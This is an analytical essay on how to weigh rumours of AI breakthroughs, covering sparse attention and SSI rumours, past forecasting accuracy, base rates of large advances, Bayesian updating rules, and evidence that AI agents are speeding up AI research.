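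With *k* at 2,000, full attention needs about 32 million comparisons for a text of 8,000 tokens, while sparse attention needs at most 16 million, or half as many. For a million tokens, full attention needs about 500 billion and sparse attention at most 2 billion, a 250-fold reduction. Sparse attention could therefore be a small improvement for people who write emails but a large advance for people who want to load an entire software project at once.

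But reducing the computation for attention by a factor of 250 speeds up the whole model by less than that. With short texts, most of the computation happens outside attention. If attention accounts for a fifth of the work, eliminating it would make the model only 1.25 times faster. The model also has to decide which 2,000 tokens matter. DeepSeek had published a method of this kind in September 2025, in which a small component that needs little computation scores every earlier token and the main model attends to the 2,048 with the highest scores. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half as a result. The scoring still compares every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, though from a much lower level. A company that claims to have eliminated quadratic growth must explain how it finds the right tokens without looking at all of them.

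Subquadratic admitted that it had not trained its model from scratch. This is a legitimate approach, and DeepSeek also added sparse attention to a model it had already trained. But it makes a good benchmark score weaker evidence for the new attention. If a company changes the attention in a capable existing model and trains it a little more, the score may come almost entirely from the original model. The company therefore needs to compare its version with the original and show that it is much cheaper to run on long texts and loses little accuracy. A good score also wouldn't show that a network can learn language from the beginning with the new attention, which a lab would need to know before using it for its next big training run.

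Appen, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, evaluated the model. An outside evaluation makes it less likely that a start-up has invented its scores or picked only the flattering ones. Testing the finished model can show how accurately and how fast it handles long documents, but not how much of the accuracy came from the inherited weights. To find that out, someone would have to train two copies of the original model on the same additional data, one with the new attention and one without. Until then, an outsider could reasonably believe that Subquadratic had a useful method for long texts without becoming much more confident that it would replace ordinary attention.

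Pathway, another start-up, has been more open about a more unusual idea. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a language model in which artificial neurons interact mostly with their neighbours, and connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger as the model processes text. Pathway's researchers trained versions with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and found that they matched GPT-2-style transformers of the same size trained on the same data. They also published code.

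Outsiders could therefore repeat Pathway's experiment, which they couldn't do with only a finished model. The claim was also more modest, since matching a transformer at a billion parameters gives no compute-equivalent gain. The case for a large advance depends on the design doing better at larger scales, or on its strengthening connections becoming a form of lasting memory. The paper gives reasons to hope for both, but many architectures have matched the transformer at this size without replacing it.

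### Hints about continual learning

By 2026 the rumours had largely shifted to continual learning, and Anthropic's leaders had helped to start them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that in 2026 it "gets solved in a satisfying way". Some people online wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something that others didn't.

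Douglas's prediction has a date, which makes it more useful than most hints, but it leaves open what would count as satisfying. Models can already keep written notes between conversations, and some people would accept that as a solution. Others would require the weights to change without the model losing older skills. To hold Douglas to the prediction, a forecaster would have had to ask before the year began which of these would count.

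The most dramatic rumours concerned Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. Over the next two years, the company published no research and released no product. On 27 July 2026 it announced a partnership with Nvidia. SSI would get access to Nvidia's new computing platform, Vera Rubin (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026), and Nvidia would invest $5 billion. Nvidia had reportedly seen some of SSI's private research first.

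Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* concluded that Nvidia would not have invested so much without being reasonably sure that Sutskever's work was going somewhere. This argument has some merit, because five billion dollars is a lot to risk and Nvidia employs people who can judge technical work.

Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI needs. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) notes that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. If SSI spends $4 billion of the money on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia keeps 70% of the price after production costs, Nvidia gets back $2.8 billion and has $2.2 billion at risk. (The sales offset less of the risk if chips are so scarce that Nvidia could have sold the same ones to another buyer.) Nvidia has also agreed to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, so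 its stake in SSI may show only that it wants a share of every approach that might work.

Investors were backing many such companies, which can't all have found the next large advance. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 new research labs that had raised a total of $23 billion over two years.

### Four hints and one name

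In August people began to connect several remarks:

| Who | What they said | Did they name SSI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides | SSI planned to release its first model in August | Yes |
| Martin Casado, partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | A model Casado had just tried would be the year's most important release | No |
| Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news | According to unverified rumours, a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning | No |
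| A researcher at the University of Toronto | A model from a secretive company had unlimited context and knew everything the researcher had written in 15 years | No |

机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, treats the first three as clues pointing to Sutskever. It argues that Casado could plausibly have had early access because Andreessen Horowitz backed SSI. Globes combined Baker's date with the Toronto post and reported that SSI seemed to have found a way to update a model's weights while it reads a document, without the loss of knowledge or safety training that had made earlier attempts fail.

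Only Baker had mentioned SSI, and Baker's remark, as the Chinese article reports it, did not mention continual learning. Baker's firm also owned part of SSI. According to Globes, some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, so those investors had an interest in talk of an imminent launch.

The Toronto post is weak evidence of continual learning even if SSI did build the model. The model could have held 15 years of someone's writing in a very long context. It might also have searched the web, or the writing might have been in its original training data. None of these requires the weights to change while the model is in use. A simple test would have been to teach the model something new and private, then ask about it in a fresh conversation with no notes or search tool. The researcher would also have needed to check that the model hadn't become worse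 at anything else.

August ended without a launch. Singh, writing in October, described SSI's funding and aims but mentioned no released model, and there seem to be no reports of one between then and early December. Either an investor's confident date was wrong or the company changed its mind. The missed date doesn't show that the research failed, since fewer than 35% of the 29 labs in a count Singh cites had released anything commercial, and SSI has always said that it doesn't want to be rushed into selling products.

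Casado may have been talking about a different company. On 15 September TypeSafe AI, a start-up founded by Diogo Almeida, Sasha Sheng and Erik Gafni, launched a model called Jev. Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026) explains that Jev uses a transformer to produce probabilities rather than text. Other software can act on these probabilities, such as the chance that a payment is fraudulent. The company says they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things to which Jev gives a 70% chance should turn out to be true.

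*TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (9 October 2026) announced that TypeSafe AI had raised $870 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, and that Casado was joining its board. The timing and the investor both fit the August post, which makes Jev a good candidate. This is still a guess, because Casado could have seen models from several companies.

If the guess is right, Casado's post came from someone whose firm was about to invest heavily in the product. TypeSafe AI says that a third of the Fortune 500 use Jev. Infobae points out that TypeSafe hasn't named these companies and that the evidence of its growth comes from its own reports. Jev may be a valuable product, but it has no obvious connection with continual learning. It also can't be the model in the Toronto post if that model was holding a conversation. The four hints could easily have been about three different companies.

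A forecaster can allow for this uncertainty by taking an average of the possible likelihood ratios, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a hint has a 20% chance of being about SSI, and would have a likelihood ratio of 3 if it were. If it is about another company, the ratio is 1, because the hint is not evidence about SSI. The overall ratio is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4.

If the forecaster began with a 5% chance that SSI had a large advance, and gave Nvidia's investment a likelihood ratio of only 2 because Nvidia also had an interest in selling chips, the probability would rise to about 10%. The August hints, treated as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 1.4, would raise it to 13%. If 40% of labs with a large advance would meet a launch date that an investor had announced, compared with 20% of labs without one, the missed date has a ratio of 60/80, or 0.75, and brings the probability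 back to 10%. These inputs are guesses, and someone who thought that Nvidia's engineers had examined the research closely might reasonably end up at 20%, but the published hints could not have justified how nearly certain some people sounded about SSI in late August.

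## How forecasts have fared and how to revise them

The estimates for SSI all started from a 5% prior, which was a guess. Forecasters can improve on that guess by comparing old forecasts with what happened, to see whether people tend to expect too much or too little of AI, and by counting how often large advances have arrived.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected forecasts about threats to humanity from 169 people. Some were experts in a relevant field, and the others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* the institute scores the 38 questions that now have answers. Four were about AI, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

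| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four questions aren't independent, because a single mistake about the pace of AI could cause all four misses. Counted as one surprise, the misses favour the experts by a factor of only about 3. Multiplying the probabilities in each column, as if the questions were independent, would raise that factor to about 65, and someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then strongly prefer the experts' view of AI.

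The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. When forecasting how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, the experts gave a median of 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. So their low AI forecasts don't come from generally expecting little of technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule either. The questions somewhat favored the rule, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of human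 extinction, so a good record on benchmarks is little help in judging who is right about the long run.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. In a review written with two forecasting groups, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
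| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

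The forecasters' predictions were too high for SWE-bench Verified and for public concern. Some had argued that labs train specifically for SWE-bench and that benchmark scores quickly approach the maximum once they start to climb. Those are sensible arguments, and Epoch AI was slightly puzzled that the scores didn't rise as far as predicted. On Cybench, some forecasters had expected labs to avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

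The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many people assumed it would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even with an up-to-date starting figure of $6.4 billion, tripling gives only $19.2 billion.

These forecasters came mainly from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later predicted benchmark scores about as accurately, so someone can predict next year's scores well and still be wrong about what they lead to.

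In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that people would have forecast well if they had allowed six to 18 months for anything those leaders promised in six.

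Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models passed that by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In *AI 2027*, a scenario many people considered extreme, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events had moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

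Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Experts haven't always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey, taken six years before ChatGPT, in which 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. The article concludes that their forecasts were about right overall. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The recent errors are mostly about what models can do and how much revenue they generate.

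### What the misses show

Sceptics were wrong about the Olympiad, and such misses are evidence about the pace of the whole field. That pace can be high for several reasons, so the misses don't show that sceptics are probably wrong about the latest rumoured technique too.

Suppose a forecaster gives a new idea a 5% chance of success, then learns that AI is improving twice as fast as they had thought. Labs may be trying twice as many ideas or spending more on chips, and neither would change the idea's chance of success. Or each idea may be twice as likely to succeed, which would raise the 5% to 10%. A forecaster who finds the three explanations equally likely should raise their estimate to about 7%.

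FrontierMath shows how rapid progress can surprise people without any single breakthrough. Todd came to see that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Odds measure these steps more exactly. A score of 2% means that a model solves one problem for every 49 it fails, and a score of 40.7% means that it solves about two for every three it fails. The odds of success doubled about five times in 2025, and about four and a half times more in the first nine months of 2026, when the score went from 40.7% to 94%. The second period looks much more dramatic than the first in percentage points, but progress was only slightly faster in doublings per month.

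Todd gives another reason the forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable compromise, but the faster trend continued.

Many forecasters are also too sure of themselves. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure were right. On a question about how an AI would place in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them. People who expected rapid progress were as overconfident as those who expected little.

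### Counting large advances

A forecaster can estimate how often large advances arrive by counting past ones. The simplest model assumes that they arrive at random, at a constant average rate. If *n* of them arrived in *T* years, the rate is *n*/*T*, and the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is:

1 − e^(−*nt*/*T*)

The table, which covers the 11 years from 2016 to 2026, gives the chance of at least one large advance in the next three years. That chance depends heavily on what counts as large.

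| What counts | Advances | Chance within three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gain of at least a hundredfold: the Transformer | 1 | 24% |
| A gain of at least tenfold, or a new kind of task: the Transformer and reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 2 | 42% |
| The same, with disputed cases: also the Chinchilla correction, step-by-step reasoning and mixture-of-experts | 5 | 74% |

The disputed cases could be counted either way, so two people can agree about the whole history of the field and still give estimates of 42% and 74%. They would need to compare their lists, not just argue about the percentages, to see why they disagree.

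The estimate also depends on the starting date. Residual connections appeared in 2015, just outside the window. Starting a year earlier and including them would raise the stricter count to three in 12 years and the chance to 53%.

Two events are also very little data. If the true rate were one advance every 20 years, there would be an 11% chance of two or more in 11 years. If it were one every two years, there would be a 9% chance of two or fewer. The data therefore don't rule out either rate, but the chance of at least one advance within three years is 14% under the first and 78% under the second.

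One way to allow for this is to treat all possible rates as equally likely before counting, and then average over those that remain plausible. The chance of at least one advance in the next *t* years becomes:

1 − (*T*/(*T* + *t*))^(*n* + 1)

With two advances in 11 years, that gives a 51% chance of another in the next three. A common alternative starts with more weight on low rates, replaces *n* + 1 with *n* + ½, and gives 45%. Neither figure is far from 42%, but the forecast now changes with new evidence. Three years without a large advance would lower the averaged version's chance for the following three from 51% to 44%, while a forecaster who was certain of the rate would keep the same estimate.

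All these figures are for the whole field. To turn them into a prior for one rumoured technique, a forecaster needs to know how many rumours there are. Suppose outsiders hear 20 serious rumours in three years, and these cover every large advance. At a rate of two large advances per 11 years, they should expect about 0.55 in those three years, so the average rumour has a 2.7% chance of referring to one. At five per 11 years, the chance is 6.8%. The 5% used for SSI is within this range, but someone who counted every vague post as a serious rumour would need a much lower figure.

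### Why expected updates must balance

A forecaster who starts with a sensible prior can still revise it badly. One check on revisions is that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose someone puts the chance of reaching a milestone by 2030 at 40%. They think the next big model is equally likely to be impressive or disappointing, and that an impressive one would raise their estimate to 50%. Then a disappointing one must lower it to 30%. If they would stay at 40% after a disappointment, their average future estimate is 45%, and they should say 45% now.

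In the 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he had expected language models to improve, but seeing them improve still made the risks feel more real. He argues that people who can predict they will worry more once they see the technology should worry more now. The same reasoning applies to excitement. An investor who knows that every polished demonstration leaves them more optimistic should either become more optimistic before the next one or discount the feeling when it comes.

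The rule also limits how often a low estimate can end up high. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance should see at most a 10% chance of their estimate ever reaching 50%, because 10% of 50% is already 5%.

Zvi applied a version of this rule to METR's report on Anthropic, writing that anyone who made a major update because of it must have made a mistake earlier. That is too strong, because a forecaster who gives an outcome a 10% chance should make a big update whenever it happens, and across many such forecasts it should happen about one time in ten. The criticism is fair if the result was predictable from what insiders had already said, or if the same forecaster keeps being surprised in the same direction. The superforecasters' predictions on the four AI questions look like the second case, though they made all four at once, so they could not learn from the first miss.

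Overreaction to single releases is harder to notice, because each change of mind seems reasonable when it happens. The balance rule provides a test. If a forecaster's changes of mind are unpredictable, the squares of those changes should add up, on average, to no more than *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For someone who starts at 40%, the limit is 0.24. A change of 20 percentage points has a square of 0.04, so six of them reach the limit, and by then the question should be practically settled. Someone who has moved by 20 points after each of the last dozen releases and is still unsure has almost certainly been reacting to noise.

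On FrontierMath, anyone who treated OpenAI's 25% for o3 as a new trend, and then did the same with Epoch AI's 10% for the released version, would have become far more optimistic and then far more pessimistic within a few months. The median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, by contrast, was almost exactly right.

It can also take several models to tell a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress. According to Zvi, people who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that one of them, Mythos, was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models that METR examined were also above the old trend, which made a faster rate the better explanation.

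### When AI does part of the research

The count of past advances comes almost entirely from years when people did all the research. If AI now does some of it, forecasts based on the old rate may be too low.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has some of the best figures. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep their agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 30% of their team's computing power.

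Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Agents were also doing about 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May, though that doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of a general index of AI capability. That is 17% more than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year, which starts in late 2024 and so covers a different period.

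METR found a bigger change at Anthropic, where scores on a similar index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR didn't credit a single research breakthrough either. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a breakthrough, a hiring spree or a lot of new data might have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it lasted. Infobae reports that METR had doubts about its own figure, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

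If large advances now arrive faster by the same factor, the three-year chance of one rises from 42%, the estimate based on two advances in 11 years, to 51% at the low end of METR's range (1.3 times the old pace), 66% at twice the old pace, and 81% at the high end (three times the old pace). But a lab could double its pace entirely through small improvements, and agents may be better at producing those than at producing an advance as large as the Transformer.

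The most obvious limit is compute. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, the software developer Andrew O'Shei argues that faster coding mainly shifts the delay to a later stage. Engineers can prepare an experiment in hours instead of days, but it still can't run until chips are available. If a team has 1,000 chip-hours a week and each experiment needs 100, it can run ten experiments a week, however quickly its agents write the code. In an earlier report from September 2026, OpenAI likewise called compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other limits disappear. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, though OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal.

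A team can get around the limit by running smaller experiments, but that works badly for ideas like the Chinchilla correction, whose value is visible only at scale.

The other limit is choosing which ideas to test at scale. In the earlier example, researchers tried 100 ideas and 23 passed a first test, but only 4 of those helped at scale. Suppose agents let the lab try 1,000 ideas of the same quality, so that 230 pass and 40 of those would help at scale. If the lab has only enough chips to test 23 at scale, and can't tell which are the most promising, it will still find about 4. If the extra ideas are worse, so that only 2 in 100 help, the share of passing ideas that would help at scale falls from 17% to under 8%, and the lab finds fewer than 2.

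Much therefore depends on whether AI can judge ideas as well as carry them out, and for now people seem to be better at judging them. OpenAI's researchers said that agents lacked research taste and credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some of the pre-training researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two months later, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their main idea had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher thought people were still better at choosing ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

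AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more direct test. Researchers gave agents the questions that their own two unpublished AI papers had answered, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. They found some of the directions the agents had proposed impressive, but the agents dropped these after testing them on poor or artificial data. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, abandoning a good idea after a bad test is the kind of mistake that would keep extra experiments from producing large advances.

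METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic removed this analysis from the published version.

A forecaster who started at 42% might therefore move to between 50% and 60%. Doubling the rate would imply a larger increase, but compute and judgement haven't improved as much as coding. The prior for a single rumoured technique should change less, and may not change at all. If labs produce twice as many large advances and three times as many exciting candidates, each candidate is less likely to be a large advance than before.

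### A full revision, from rumour to replication

Suppose a reporter in early 2027 describes excitement at a lab about a new training method. A forecaster should first write down a claim that can turn out false, for example that the method gives at least a tenfold compute-equivalent gain over a well-tuned transformer at 10^23 operations. Outsiders may then find a gain of 3 at 10^21 operations, 4.5 at 10^22 and 6.75 at 10^23. The claim would be false, even though the gain would just pass tenfold at 10^24 if the trend held. A forecaster who hadn't specified the scale in advance could choose whether to call this result a success or a failure.

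The test is affordable. At mid-2025 prices, the transformer's run would cost about $70,000, and the new method's run, at a tenth of the size, would cost about $7,000. Tuning and repeated runs would multiply these costs.

The forecaster should also decide in advance what would lower the estimate:

- The lab publishes neither a method nor scores within a year.
- The gain mostly disappears when someone tunes the transformer as carefully as the new method.
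- The gain shrinks as the models get larger.
- The method does well only on benchmarks that existed before the lab developed it.

A set of 10,000 hypothetical techniques like this one, of which 5% are large advances, shows how far each stage should move the estimate. As before, staff are visibly excited about 90% of the large advances and 30% of the others. The remaining rates are guesses, chosen to match the likelihood ratios given earlier for a published result and an independent reproduction.

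| Evidence so far | Large advances | Other techniques | Chance of a large advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| A reporter describes excited staff | 450 | 2,850 | 14% |
| The lab publishes its method and strong scores | 300 | 570 | 34% |
| Independent groups reproduce the tenfold gain | 240 | 23 | 91% |

Each row counts only the techniques that reached that stage, and the ones that drop out show how much to lower the estimate after bad news. Among the techniques that excited staff, 150 large advances and 2,280 others are never published. If the year passes without a paper, the estimate should therefore fall from 14% to about 6%. This is still slightly above the starting estimate because a lab with a real advance may prefer to keep it secret.

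If the lab publishes but outsiders can't reproduce the gain, 60 large advances and 547 other techniques remain, and the estimate falls from 34% to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero, because a lab can leave out an essential detail and outsiders can make mistakes.

At every stage, the possible updates average out to the current estimate. After the announcement, the forecaster's estimate is 34%, with about a 30% chance of rising to 91% and a 70% chance of falling to 10%. Someone who has just read an impressive paper should therefore expect that they will probably become less impressed. If they don't, they either believe the chance of a large advance is well above 34% or haven't thought about how a failed replication would change their estimate.

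Most people care less about the technique than about what it might lead to. The earlier forecaster gave a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if a technique worked and a 20% chance if it didn't. With the estimates in the table, their forecast starts at 22% and rises to 25% after the rumour, 34% after the paper and 57% after the replication. The replication adds 23 points, compared with 3 for the rumour, which might get the most attention online.

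The result should also change the forecast for the field. A confirmed advance in 2027 would bring the count to three in 12 years and raise the chance of another within three years from 42% to 53%, before adjusting for AI's help with research. If this technique fails and nothing else qualifies that year, the count stays at two in 12 years and the chance falls to 39%.
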